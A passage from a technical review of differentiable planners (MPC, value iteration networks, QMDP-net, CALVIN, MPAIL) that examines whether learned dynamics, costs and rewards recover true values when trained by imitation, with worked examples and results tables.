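The paper says that the planners recovered the true cost and dynamics in many cases, but its plots for these tasks show losses on the expert's actions and not errors in the parameters. For the pendulum, parameter errors would be hard to interpret anyway. Apart from constant factors, its angular acceleration is

g sin θ / l + u / (ml²)

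where m is the mass, l the length, g gravity, θ the angle and u the torque. Doubling g and l and dividing m by four leaves both terms unchanged. No recording of the pendulum's motion can separate these two sets of parameters, so the most that any method can recover is the two ratios g/l and 1/(ml²). The cost weights have a similar freedom, because multiplying all of them by the same number changes no action.

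Wang, Loewen and colleagues, in *Empowering Neural Networks with Control and Planning Abilities* (2024), repeated the two tasks with more accurate gradients, which include the curvature that the earlier method leaves out. For the cart, the error in the cost parameters was 18% lower than with the earlier gradients, but over 250 passes through the data the plotted errors stayed between roughly 1.6 and 2.6, far from zero. The missing curvature explains only a small part of the difficulty in recovering the cost. Some of the remaining error may come from weights that are wrong only by a common factor, and longer training might also have reduced it. When the cost was known and the dynamics were unknown, their planner imitated much better than both the LSTM and system identification.

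### An expert the learner cannot represent

In all the tests so far, some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. But real machines have friction, wear and other effects that the equations omit. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* tested this kind of mismatch on a pendulum with damping and wind that the learner's equations left out. Imitation training matched the expert better than system identification did, although its model predicted the pendulum's motion slightly less accurately.

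The one-step controller shows how this can happen. Suppose the true next state is y = x + u + 0.5, where 0.5 is the wind, and the cost is still u² + y². The expert chooses −0.75 at x = 1 and −1.25 at x = 2. The learner's model is y = ax + bu, which has no term for wind. The table compares the models the two methods find from these two demonstrations.

| Method | Fitted model | Prediction errors at x = 1 and x = 2 | Planned actions |
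|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | y = −u | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Imitation | y = 1.3x + u | −0.2 and 0.1 | −0.65 and −1.3 |

System identification finds a model that predicts perfectly and is useless for planning. The expert always balances effort against the outcome, so y = −u holds throughout its data. A planner that believes this equation thinks that any push only makes things worse, and does nothing. Imitation training raises a from 1 to 1.3, which makes up for part of the wind, and its actions are close to the expert's even though its predictions are worse. (Other pairs of a and b would give the same actions.)

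The imitation loss only partly explains the advantage over system identification, though. System identification would also find y = 1.3x + u if it could use transitions with varied actions that are unrelated to the state and average zero. It fails here because it learns only from the expert's data. The pendulum test also used the expert's trajectories, so better data might have narrowed the gap there too.

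The paper argues that engineers rarely want a dynamics model for its own sake, and that the loss of the final task should guide what the model learns. The result supports this for imitation on one pendulum with one kind of mismatch. It also shows that the parameters lose their physical meaning. An engineer who read a = 1.3 as a property of the machine would be wrong, because that value partly accounts for the wind.

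A mismatch between the planner's horizon and the expert's can distort the learned cost in the same way. *ZipMPC* (2025) trains a controller with a short horizon to imitate one with a long horizon. A neural network adds corrections to the short controller's cost, and training compares the two plans over the steps that both cover. In the one-step example without wind, a planner with one decision and the true cost chooses −0.5x, while an expert with two decisions begins with −0.6x. The planner matches the expert only if the weight on the next state rises from 1 to 1.5, so recovering the expert's true cost would make it a worse imitator.

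### Robots with more unknown parameters

*Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* learns the dynamics and the cost together for a cart with a pole, a two-link robot arm, a quadrotor and a landing rocket. The unknown parts of the dynamics are physical constants such as masses, lengths and moments of inertia, and the cost is again a weighted distance to a goal. The researchers fixed the weight on effort at 1 because the cost would otherwise be ambiguous. They ran five trials per system from random starting values. On the cart, arm and quadrotor, the imitation loss fell much lower than that of a policy trained to copy the expert without a planner.

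The loss compares states as well as actions, and the expert's states follow the true dynamics. The data therefore contain the information that system identification would use, so these results do not show how much of the model could be recovered from actions alone. The main plots also report the imitation loss, not the errors in the masses or weights.

Xu, Molloy and Gould (2023), in *Revisiting Implicit Differentiation for Learning Problems in Optimal Control*, used the same four kinds of system but also made the limits on states and actions unknown, which gave 9 to 12 parameters per system. Each trial started from the true values plus random noise, so the experiment tests whether training can correct a rough estimate, not whether it can find the values with no prior knowledge.

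Numerical problems alone could make a training run fail. Without limits, Xu and colleagues' method and the Pontryagin method should compute identical gradients. Their results were almost identical on three systems, but on the cart the Pontryagin gradients failed in two of the five trials and the imitation loss jumped. With limits, an extended version of the Pontryagin method failed to reduce the loss, while Xu and colleagues' method reduced it steadily on all four systems.

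Xu and colleagues' most direct check against a true value tests whether a learner can recover the robot arm's limits. They point out that a learner whose solver uses a logarithmic barrier cannot recover the true limit, because the barrier keeps actions strictly inside the learner's own limit. To reproduce an expert's maximum force of 0.8, for example, the learner has to set its limit above 0.8. In the test on the arm, their own method, which has no barrier, came closer to the true value. The smoothing that helps training therefore also introduces an error into what the planner learns.

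Work from 2026 still uses teachers with known parameters. *lapanda* (2026), a solver for constrained problems, learns from teacher solutions either by comparing its planned states and actions with the teacher's or by running the controller and comparing the resulting trajectory with a demonstration. The paper describes the second method as a test of whether the parameters "recover the desired closed-loop policy". Recovering the policy is a weaker goal than recovering the teacher's parameters.

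### Neural networks as dynamics models

A learner that doesn't know the equations of motion needs a more flexible model, usually a neural network. Look and colleagues put one inside a planner for swinging a pole upright on a cart, using no prior knowledge of the physics. They took states from the expert's trajectories, applied random actions in the simulator, and trained the network directly to predict the true next states, rather than training it through the planner. They used imitation to learn only the cost, which was the distance to an unknown target state. The expert's actions were hidden, so the loss compared states.

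The expert supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps each. In tests from similar starting positions, the planner's average cost was 13.7, compared with 14.6 for behaviour cloning and 9.2 for the expert. When Look and colleagues doubled the variance of the starting positions, the planner's cost rose to 14.7 and behaviour cloning's to 18.4. The planner performed better from unfamiliar starting positions, though the uncertainty on its 14.7 was fairly large (±1.9).

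In this experiment the network learned the dynamics by system identification and the cost by something close to classical IRL. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) splits the learning in the same way. For its tasks beyond navigation, including a simulated four-legged "Ant", it trains the dynamics model on the squared error between predicted and observed next states. It reuses transitions from many episodes, which helps to stabilise training.

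Flexible models can be hard to fit even to recorded motion. When *Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* fitted the correct equations of the robot arm to recorded motion, the loss fell almost to zero. When it used a neural network instead, with a smaller learning rate, the plotted loss was still in the hundreds after thousands of updates. An imitation loss provides less information about the dynamics than recorded motion does, and neither Look and colleagues nor the 2025 paper relied on it to train a neural dynamics model. Their results therefore leave open whether a planner could recover the dynamics with a neural network from expert actions alone.

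## Differentiable planners used to infer rewards from demonstrations

Some researchers build a planner into a network to infer the reward an expert is pursuing. Most of them supply the dynamics or learn them from other data, but one group instead had the network learn how the expert plans, including the mistakes the expert makes.

A learned reward is harder to check than a physical quantity such as a pendulum's mass. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a cell-by-cell comparison with the true reward can make a usable reward look wrong. Researchers therefore usually check rewards through behaviour. The easiest measure is how often a planner using the learned reward chooses the expert's move. Researchers can also run the planner on new maps and count how often it reaches the goal, or compute how much of the true reward it would collect, but both take more work. These measures sometimes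 rank the same rewards in opposite orders.

### Known moves, unknown terrain

*Rover-IRL* (Pflueger, Agha and Sukhatme) uses a VIN to plan routes for Mars rovers. A rover's cameras show only the ground nearby, while orbital images cover the whole region in less detail. The network turns an orbital image and a goal into a reward map, from which the VIN computes values. The rover's existing short-range planner could then use these values to choose between the places it can see.

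The original VIN learned its table of moves. Pflueger and colleagues fixed the table to nine known moves, one step in each of eight directions or staying put, and trained only the reward network. This rules out solutions like the reversed corridor, where wrong moves and a wrong reward cancel out. But the table is still the same for every cell, so the network can represent impassable cells only as low rewards.

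They also changed how the planner computes values. Ordinary value iteration takes the highest Q-value in each cell, so gradients reach only the rewards along routes that currently look best. Their soft version takes an average:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), where π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b)

Suppose a cell has two moves with Q-values of 1 and 0. Taking the maximum gives the cell a value of 1, which a small change to the lower Q-value doesn't affect. The soft version gives the moves weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the cell's value is 0.73. Raising the lower Q-value by 0.1 then increases the cell's value by about 0.009. Training can therefore correct the rewards on a route the planner currently rejects.

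On random 32-by-32 grids, the soft planner's best move matched the demonstrated move 89% of the time, compared with 70–75% for a planner using the ordinary maximum. Some mismatches are harmless, because two routes can be equally short.

For Mars, the demonstrations came from a planning tool that engineers used to assess Jezero Crater as a landing site. The tool finds the fastest route using rules that expert rover drivers wrote, based on terrain type, rocks and slope. Pflueger and colleagues trained on about 8,100 patches of terrain, each 64 metres across with one route, and the match with the demonstrations on the remaining patches approached 75%. They also inspected the maps by eye and found that the learned routes tended to avoid rippled ground, as the tool's did. One learned route went around a group of rocks where the tool had gone straight, probably because the tool's terrain labels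 were too coarse. They did not compare the learned reward with the tool's travel times, which would have been a more direct check.

### A robot that sees only part of the map

In *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration in Partially Observable Environments*, Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov considered a robot that has to discover obstacles with a short-range laser scanner. The learner knows the robot's position, the goal and the effect of each of the eight possible moves. It learns from the expert's moves how to turn scans into an obstacle map and the map into costs. The map holds a score for each cell, which every new scan of the cell raises or lowers.

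The planner is A*, a search algorithm that examines only promising cells. Its gradient is simple because the cost of the best route is the sum of the costs of its moves. A small increase in the cost of one of those moves raises the total by the same amount, and small changes elsewhere have no effect. For each of the eight possible first moves, A* finds the best route that begins with it. Training lowers the costs along the route that begins with the expert's move and raises the costs along the others, with larger increases for routes whose first move has a higher probability under the current policy.

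The table shows results on maps of 100 by 100 cells. DeepMaxEnt is an earlier IRL method that computes costs from laser readings without building an obstacle map. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without a collision and took at most twice the minimum number of steps.

| Source of the costs | Agreement with expert's moves | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 for open ground and 100 for obstacles | 42.2% | 100.0% |
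| The same two costs, but learned | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Neural network applied to the obstacle map | 95.1% | 90.1% |
| DeepMaxEnt | 93.7% | 31.1% |

The fixed costs matched the expert's moves least often but were the only ones that always led to the goal. DeepMaxEnt matched the expert almost as often as the best network but failed on more than two thirds of the maps. The expert planned on the complete map, so it could steer around obstacles that the robot had not yet scanned. A cost function that reproduces such moves isn't necessarily better for a robot that has only its scans. The match rates in *Rover-IRL* are therefore weak evidence about its reward, even though the moves were known.

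### Learning a demonstrator's mistakes

Both systems assume that the expert plans well, but people make systematic mistakes. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes good planning might conclude that the student wanted to finish late. Shah and colleagues tested whether a VIN could learn how a demonstrator plans, including any biases, and then help infer what the demonstrator wants.

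Researchers can adjust the VIN's weights to teach it to plan like the demonstrator, or instead adjust its input rewards to find those that would make it act as the demonstrator did.

Algorithm 1 needs some tasks where the demonstrator's reward is known:

1. Train the VIN to predict the demonstrator's moves on 7,000 grids with known rewards.
2. Freeze the VIN and adjust the rewards on 1,000 other grids until its predictions match the demonstrator's moves there.

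Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal:

1. Train the VIN to predict an optimal planner's moves on simulated grids.
2. Freeze the VIN and infer a first estimate of the rewards on the demonstrator's 8,000 grids.
3. Adjust the VIN and the rewards together.

Both algorithms also assume that the demonstrator plans the same way on every grid. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

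They simulated the demonstrators, so they knew the true rewards. Each grid had 14 by 14 cells, seven of them with a reward or penalty, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Besides an optimal planner, there were five biased ones:

- A naive discounter overvalues rewards that are close in time. It sets out for a large reward, passes a small one and stays there.
- A sophisticated discounter has the same weakness but anticipates it, and takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation.
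- A myopic planner looks only a few steps ahead.
- An overconfident planner underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties.
- An underconfident planner overestimates that chance and makes long detours.

The last two planners had the correct goal but an inaccurate dynamics model. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making 12 demonstrators in all. The worse a move was, the less likely the noisy version was to take it.

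Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by giving it to an optimal planner and measuring the true reward the planner collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows their results averaged over the demonstrators with and without noise.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIN trained on optimal moves | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| VIN trained on noisy but unbiased moves | 75% | 85% | 80% |
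| VIN from Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| VIN from Algorithm 2 | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact value iteration | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Both algorithms did much better than assuming an optimal demonstrator when the demonstrator was noisy, but almost no better otherwise. For each of the 12 demonstrators, Algorithm 2 scored within 2.5 points of the better result from assuming either an optimal or a noisy demonstrator. This is useful when nobody knows how noisy the demonstrator is, but it is little evidence that the VIN learned the demonstrators' biases.

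The evidence for Algorithm 1 is better. On the noisy versions of the two discounters, it scored 98.5% and 98.8%, while the better fixed assumption scored 77.3% and 74.5%. On the two overconfident demonstrators, however, it scored about five points lower than the better fixed assumption.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. When they replaced the VIN with exact value iteration, smoothed so that gradients could pass through it, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. Their conclusion fits the results for the demonstrators without noise, but exact value iteration did much worse than either algorithm when there was noise, probably because it did not allow for random mistakes. They did not test an exact planner that allowed for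 such mistakes.

The exact planner also scored 96–97% on the two discounters without noise, although it didn't model their biases. The scoring method partly explains this. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator without noise usually ends up at the best square, and a planner that identifies this square can collect nearly all the reward by going there and staying.

### How a wrong planner can hide a wrong reward

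Suppose a person in a corridor walks left to a reward of 1, two steps away, although a reward of 5 lies six steps to the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward on the right is worth 2.95 from the starting point and the one on the left only 0.9, so going left is a mistake. The person may be planning only three steps ahead, but the same walk also fits a perfect planner who doesn't care about the square on the right. An assistant that acted on the second explanation would never help the person reach that square.

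More demonstrations don't settle the question if each map has its own unknown reward, because the learner can assume on every map that the distant square is worth little. Known rewards prevent this, because a learner that knows the square on the right is worth 5 can explain the walk only by the person's planning. Algorithm 1 is given known rewards for 7,000 grids. Algorithm 2 instead starts from an optimal planner and relies on training to change it no more than the demonstrations require.

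Shah and colleagues tested how much this starting point matters by training the VIN and the rewards together from scratch. The inferred rewards became almost worthless, earning 2.6% of the maximum. Yet the combination predicted the demonstrator's moves better than the full algorithm did. On grids with the same rewards but rearranged walls, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for Algorithm 2. Exact value iteration, whose reward earned 98.1% of the maximum, predicted only 25.7%. (Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all these figures.)

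In the run from scratch, nothing in the training required high numbers in the VIN's reward input to mark desirable states. Any encoding that let the VIN reproduce the moves would do, including one with the signs reversed. An ordinary planner maximizes these numbers, so it cannot use such an encoding. The VIN still predicted well after the walls moved, so even a test on new maps would not have exposed the problem, which appeared only when Shah and colleagues gave the reward to a different planner.

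### Learning the reward from demonstrations and the dynamics from experience

Newer systems use different data for each part. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* describes MPAIL, a method that needs only the states the expert passed through, not the actions. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, and gives a higher reward to transitions that look more like the expert's. A sampling planner, like the path integral controllers described earlier, then searches for action sequences that earn this reward. The resulting transitions go back to the discriminator, and the cycle repeats. MPAIL is not strictly a differentiable planner, because the reward isn't trained with gradients sent back through the planner, but it also has to infer a reward from demonstrations.

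For a perfectly trained discriminator, the reward is

r(s,s') = log [ ρ_E(s,s') / ρ_π(s,s') ]

where ρ_E and ρ_π measure how often the expert and the learner make the transition from s to s'. If a transition makes up 20% of the expert's steps and 5% of the learner's, its reward is log 4 ≈ 1.39. Once the learner imitates perfectly, the two frequencies are equal and the reward is zero everywhere. This reward therefore measures what the learner still has to change, and it can't be read directly as the expert's goal. It also resembles the reward of 1 for every expert action, which fits any dynamics model. It cannot hide wrong dynamics here, because the dynamics model doesn't learn from the demonstrations.

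In the navigation tests, the researchers gave MPAIL an approximate car model that ignores slipping and suspension. They trained it in simulation on four demonstrations that began within a metre of the origin, then started the car anywhere in a square 40 metres across. Although the planner looked at most 3 metres ahead, it reached the goal from far more starting points than GAIL, an earlier method that trains a policy network against a discriminator and doesn't plan. A version of MPAIL that learned the car's dynamics from its own driving also did better than GAIL, but took longer routes from unfamiliar places.

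One test used a single recorded drive of a small real car around a track. The methods were trained in simulation and then run on the car without further training. Over its best five laps, GAIL's policy strayed from the recorded path by 0.56 metres on average. A planner that used GAIL's reward reduced this to 0.37 metres, so the reward contained useful information that GAIL's policy had not used. MPAIL, which also used its planner during training, strayed by only 0.17 metres. The two methods also calculate the reward from the discriminator differently, which may explain part of this last improvement.

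The reward MPAIL learned was informative mainly near the demonstrations. MPAIL also learns a value function, which estimates the reward beyond the planner's horizon. When the researchers removed the value function in simulation, many cars that started facing the wrong way drove around at random and never returned to the expert's route. With the real demonstration, the learned costs ranged only from −0.022 to −0.018, compared with −3 to 3 for simulated demonstrations.

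### From driving to handling objects

*Planning from Observation and Interaction* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to robot arms with cameras. Its system, MPAIL2, compresses each observation into a list of 512 numbers, called the latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. This part trains only on the robot's own transitions. MPAIL2 infers the reward from 10 or 15 demonstrations per task, which again leave out the expert's actions. To keep the reward from becoming constant, it compares the demonstrations with everything the robot has done so far, not just its latest behaviour.

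The robots learned each task from scratch in the real world, mostly in under an hour. The table gives success rates for the full system and for a version that keeps the learned dynamics and reward but acts from a policy network instead of planning. The behaviour cloning baseline also had the expert's actions. "Best" is the saved version with the highest success rate, which Han and colleagues selected after training.

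| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, final | No planning, best | No planning, final | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 61.8% | 64.0% | 34.0% | 94.1% |
| Pick up and place a block | 82.0% | 68.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 54.9% | 35.3% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 33.5% |

Planning helped MPAIL2 on all three tasks, whichever version is compared, and a variant with neither planning nor a dynamics model never succeeded. MPAIL2's advantage over behaviour cloning is less certain. Its final version was clearly better than behaviour cloning only at picking up the block, and a user who can't measure success would not know which earlier version to keep.

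These comparisons combine the effect of planning with the effect of training data, because a robot that plans also collects different data. Han and colleagues separated the two in a simulated block-pushing task by switching off the planner in networks that had trained with it. After 200 rounds of training, the system succeeded 70% of the time with the planner and 36% with its policy network alone. After 500 rounds, it succeeded 34% of the time with the planner and 63% with the policy alone. The planner was most useful while the reward was still changing and the policy had not yet adapted to it. Later, the policy had learned enough from the planner's data to work without the planner.

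Han and colleagues also tested whether the learned dynamics helped with a second task. A robot that had learned to push a block one way was given new demonstrations and had to push it the other way. Starting with the old network, it reached its best success rate of 90% after about 20 minutes, whereas a robot that started from scratch needed about 50 minutes to reach 88%. The benefit was about the same when they kept only the encoder and the dynamics and discarded the old reward, values and policy. The robot had therefore carried over knowledge of how the arm and the block behave. By the end of training, though, the robot that had started from scratch was ahead, at 80.3% against 63.5%.

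Direct checks of the dynamics and the reward gave weaker results than the success rates might suggest. On real block-pushing data, replacing the action given to the model with a different one raised its error in predicting the reward one step ahead by only about 9%, so the model made modest use of the action. In simulation, Han and colleagues ranked the robot's attempts by the learned reward and by the true reward. Late in training, the rank correlation between the two was 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

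On the real robot, the learned reward correlated strongly with how close the block ended up to the goal. But untrained reward networks gave correlations of similar size, sometimes with the wrong sign, because almost any function of the camera image changes with the block's final position. Training reliably corrected the sign, and only that correction is evidence of learning.

In another experiment relevant to keeping the two kinds of data apart, Han and colleagues let the reward and value losses also train the encoder that supplies the dynamics model with its states. In four of five runs, the latent states of the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of the training, and during those periods the reward no longer separated the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts. The average number of successes over training fell from 244 to 100.

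Shah and colleagues' run from scratch, which trained both the planner and the reward with a single loss, failed in a related way. The most credible rewards in this group come from systems that fixed the dynamics in advance or learned them from separate data. The highest score against a known reward, 98.9%, came from exact value iteration with the true dynamics. But the same planner scored as low as 8.7% when the demonstrator made random mistakes, so accurate dynamics were not enough in that case.

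## What the models inside trained planning networks look like

A planning network stores its transition kernels, rewards and values as arrays of numbers, so after training a researcher can read them out and compare them with the real ones. This is a more direct check of what the network learned than a success rate. Most published comparisons are pictures with a sentence or two of description, and few include a measured error.

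### A planner for a robot unsure of its position

*QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) extended the value iteration network to robots that have a map but don't know where on it they are. The robot keeps a belief, a probability for each position it might be in. The first part of the network, a Bayesian filter, updates this belief after every move. It shifts the probabilities with a transition kernel, multiplies each one by the chance of getting the latest sensor reading at that position, and rescales them to add up to 1.

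Suppose a robot in a five-cell corridor is equally likely to be in cell 2 or cell 4, and it moves right. Its belief is now split equally between cell 3 and cell 5. Its sensor, which is right 90% of the time, then reports a wall directly ahead. Of the two cells, only cell 5 has a wall ahead, so the probabilities become 0.9 for cell 5 and 0.1 for cell 3.

The second part is the planner. It runs value iteration as though the position were known, then averages the results over the belief b:

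q(a) = Σ b(s) Q(s,a)

This is an established approximate method called QMDP. It is fast, but it assumes that all uncertainty about the position disappears after one step, so it assigns no benefit to actions that only gather information.

The network learns a transition kernel for the filter, another for the planner, a reward map, and a sensor model. A softmax forces both kernels to be probabilities, a constraint that a VIN does not impose on its kernel. During training, the network receives the map, the goal, the starting belief, and the expert's moves and sensor readings. It never receives the robot's true position, and the loss only compares the network's moves with the expert's.

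The expert was QMDP, running on the true model. The table gives success rates in new environments for this expert, QMDP-net, and two networks with less built-in structure. Hallway2 is a standard test problem designed to expose QMDP's short-sightedness.

| Task | QMDP with the true model | QMDP-net | Planner with an LSTM as filter | Convolutional network with an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 grid | 97.6% | 98.6% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
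| 29 × 29 maze | 63.2% | 98.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| 19 × 19 maze, noisy moves and sensors | 63.1% | 93.9% | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| Hallway2 | 37.3% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 77.8% |
| Grasping an object by touch | 98.3% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 92.8% |

On a single fixed map, even a basic recurrent network reached the goal 98.0% of the time, compared with 98.6% for QMDP-net. A network can learn the routes through one building without modelling its environment.

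### "Incorrect" but useful

In the 29 by 29 maze, the trained network succeeded far more often than the expert it learned from, although both used the same planning algorithm. If the network had learned the true model, its success rate should have been close to the expert's 63.2%. The learned model must therefore differ from the true one, and Karkus and colleagues describe it as "incorrect" but useful.

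A small example shows how a wrong model can help. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in either of two places that its sensors can't tell apart. In one, turning left is worth 10 and turning right 6, and in the other the values are swapped. Staying put is worth 9 in both, because QMDP assumes that the robot will know its position one step later and can then choose the better turn. Each turn is worth 8 on average, so the robot stays. Its sensors give the same reading, so it stays again, indefinitely. If the model exaggerates the penalty for staying by more than 1, the robot turns, sees something new and finds out where it is.

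Karkus and colleagues confirmed this by changing the rewards by hand. With the true model, QMDP succeeded in 63.2% of the mazes. Multiplying the penalty for staying by 20 raised the success rate only to 65.0%. Multiplying the penalty for staying by 50 and the penalty for turning right by 10, which also broke the tie between left and right, raised it to 93.0%. The average reward, calculated with the original rewards, rose from 1.09 to 4.96.

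The dynamics stayed the same in this test, so a wrong reward is enough to produce most of the improvement. QMDP-net's success rate shows that something in its model is wrong, but not whether the error is in the reward, the transitions or the sensor model.

Karkus and colleagues trained the network only on expert runs that reached the goal. In the mazes, this removed the runs in which QMDP got stuck, so the network imitated better navigation than QMDP achieves overall. When they trained on successful and unsuccessful runs together, QMDP-net did no better than QMDP. The improvement came from the selection of the data, which the network could learn from because its model was adjustable.

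On Hallway2, the convolutional network with an LSTM also beat QMDP, 77.8% to 37.3%, although it contains no planner. Imitating successful runs can therefore produce most of the gain on that task without a planner. The mazes are better evidence for the planner, because the networks without the full structure mostly failed there.

### QMDP-net's kernels, beliefs and rewards

Karkus and colleagues published pictures of a network trained on noisy 18 by 18 grids, where a move fails 20% of the time and leaves the robot in place. The correct kernel for "left" therefore puts 0.8 on the left neighbour and 0.2 on the robot's own cell.

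The filter and the planner have different kernels for the same real moves. In the planner, the kernel in a given action's position doesn't match what that action does. Part of this mismatch may be harmless relabelling, because a final layer converts the planner's scores into real moves and can pair any kernel with any move. The filter, however, receives the move the robot actually made and has to apply the kernel with that label, so a swapped kernel would shift the belief in the wrong direction.

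The network's beliefs support this reading. Karkus and colleagues compared them with the exact beliefs from the true model in one example run and judged that the network had learned a reasonable filter. This is some evidence that it learned real dynamics from expert moves and sensor readings, with no observed positions. However, this evidence applies to the filter, while the planner's kernels determine the predicted effects of the robot's future moves.

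Forcing the filter and the planner to share one kernel sometimes made the policy worse, even though a kernel that matched the true dynamics would work for both. Another variant gave every planning iteration its own kernels and didn't require them to be probabilities. A fixed world's rules don't change from one iteration to the next, yet this variant succeeded in 95.4% of the 29 by 29 mazes and 98.7% of the noisy 19 by 19 mazes. It beat the standard QMDP-net in the noisy mazes. Evidently, a policy can navigate well on maps like the training maps without a consistent transition table.

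The kernels are also the same for every cell, so, like a VIN's, they can't represent a blocked move. Karkus and colleagues suggest that the network compensates through its rewards and sensor model. For example, if the filter's kernel moves some probability into a wall, the sensor model can remove that probability by assigning a low likelihood to every reading there.

The learned rewards are negative at obstacles and positive at the goal, which is reasonable, but they don't correspond directly to the real ones (−0.1 per step, −10 for a collision and +20 for the goal). Karkus and colleagues add that each reward applies to the situation after an action, so a reader has to interpret it together with the planner's kernel for that action. Those kernels don't match the real moves, so the reward map alone doesn't fully describe what the planner optimizes.

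### More planning than in training

Planning for longer with a learned model is an indirect way to examine it. More rounds of value iteration bring the values closer to the correct ones if the model is the true one, but may not if training has fitted the model to a particular number of rounds.

Karkus and colleagues trained QMDP-net on 30 by 30 grids with 90 planning iterations, then ran it without retraining on laser-scanned maps of real buildings, using more iterations.

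| Building | QMDP with the true model | 90 iterations | 180 iterations | 450 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Research Lab, 100 × 101 | 90.2% | 40.8% | 83.4% | 94.4% |
| Freiburg, 139 × 57 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| Belgioioso Castle, 151 × 35 | 95.8% | 60.0% | 90.6% | 95.4% |
| MIT, 41 × 83 | 94.4% | 86.2% | 96.0% | 91.4% |

Doubling the number of iterations helped in all four buildings. Raising it from 180 to 450 helped in two and slightly hurt in the other two. Karkus and colleagues attribute the declines to a learned model that doesn't match the true one and has adapted to the training setting, but declines this small are weak evidence for that. The large gains are more informative because they show that the learned kernels and rewards still work together over distances much longer than any in training. The variant with separate kernels for each iteration can't be given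 extra iterations this way, and it succeeded only 20.0% of the time in the Intel building.

### Kernels trained on observed moves

The QMDP-net pictures come from a network that learned its transitions through the imitation loss. Ishida and Henriques gave their network, CALVIN (Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network), a more direct signal. In CALVIN, a collision scored as high as some legal move in only 1.6% of maze states, compared with 24.6% for their VIN. The test is strict because it counts a state even if a legal move scores highest and the robot would not collide.

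CALVIN splits the transition model into two parts. A motion kernel P̂ describes where a move leads on open ground and is the same for every cell, like a VIN's. A separate network looks at the map and estimates Â(s,a), the probability that action a is available in cell s. Value iteration then becomes

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Â(s,a) Σ P̂(s'−s|a) V(s')

In the corridor with a wall in cell 3, an Â of 0 for "right" in cell 2 means that none of the value beyond the wall counts toward that move. With probability 1 − Â, a move leads to a failure state with its own learned reward. This is a convention, since a robot that bumps into a wall usually stays where it was, but it steers the planner away from the move. To end the task, the agent has to choose a "done" action at the target.

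Three losses train the network. The first compares the planner's scores with the expert's moves, as in a VIN. The second trains the motion kernel to predict the expert's next position from its current position and move (system identification). The third trains the availability network to predict the expert's moves. VINs are trained on the same data, but their training doesn't use the expert's successive positions to check the kernels.

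The availability loss is less direct than the motion loss. It rewards the network for predicting what the expert does, but the expert avoids many possible moves. A learned threshold has to separate impossible moves from unattractive ones, so Â may partly reflect the expert's preferences.

Ishida and Henriques removed these three losses one at a time, using mazes that the agent had to explore while seeing at most two cells ahead. CALVIN reached the target 92.2% of the time with all three losses and 84.1% without the availability loss, but only 8.3% without the loss on observed moves.

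Imitation did not lead that network to a usable model of the dynamics, even though the network could represent the correct motion kernels and had the expert's moves to learn from. A VIN handles simpler maps without such a loss, probably because its obstacle penalties can partly substitute for correct transitions.

The learned kernels are visible in a harder setting, a simulator of 3D mazes called MiniWorld, where the robot has eight headings and its motion is noisy. The kernels must represent how each move changes both position and heading, which takes 6,400 numbers for four moves (4 moves × 8 old headings × 8 new headings × 25 nearby cells). The published picture shows the forward move at each heading. According to Ishida and Henriques, the network learned this move correctly despite the noise and spreads value back from all the places where the move might end.

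They also tried adding headings to the planner without the loss on observed moves, and report that the models failed to learn correct motion kernels. They don't show those kernels, so it is unclear whether the kernels were slightly wrong, scrambled or close to random. Ishida suggests this difficulty may be why earlier researchers did not plan through fine rotations.

In most tests, the network with the more faithful model also navigated better. The table compares CALVIN with a VIN and with GPPN (Gated Path Planning Network), which replaces the maximum in value iteration with an LSTM. In the 2D tests, all three used a loss that gives more weight to steps near the target. The weighting matters because about 90% of the training steps in the exploration task come before the target is in view. With equal weights, CALVIN's success rate on that task was only 48.0%.

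| Test | VIN | GPPN | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D maze, whole map visible | 77.5% | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| 2D maze, explored step by step | 1.7% | 11.3% | 92.2% |
| The same, with eight headings | 15.2% | 28.5% | 93.7% |
| Large 3D maze (8 × 8 rooms) | 41.2% | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| Real indoor images, new scenes | 45.0% | 44.0% | 47.6% |

The last row reports a test in which the agent had to find a soda bottle using photographs that a robot had taken indoors. The difference in that row is smaller than the uncertainty on CALVIN's score (±6.0), and the test covered only three new scenes. Correct kernels can't compensate for errors in how the network interprets the images it uses for planning.

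### What a readable reward map is evidence of

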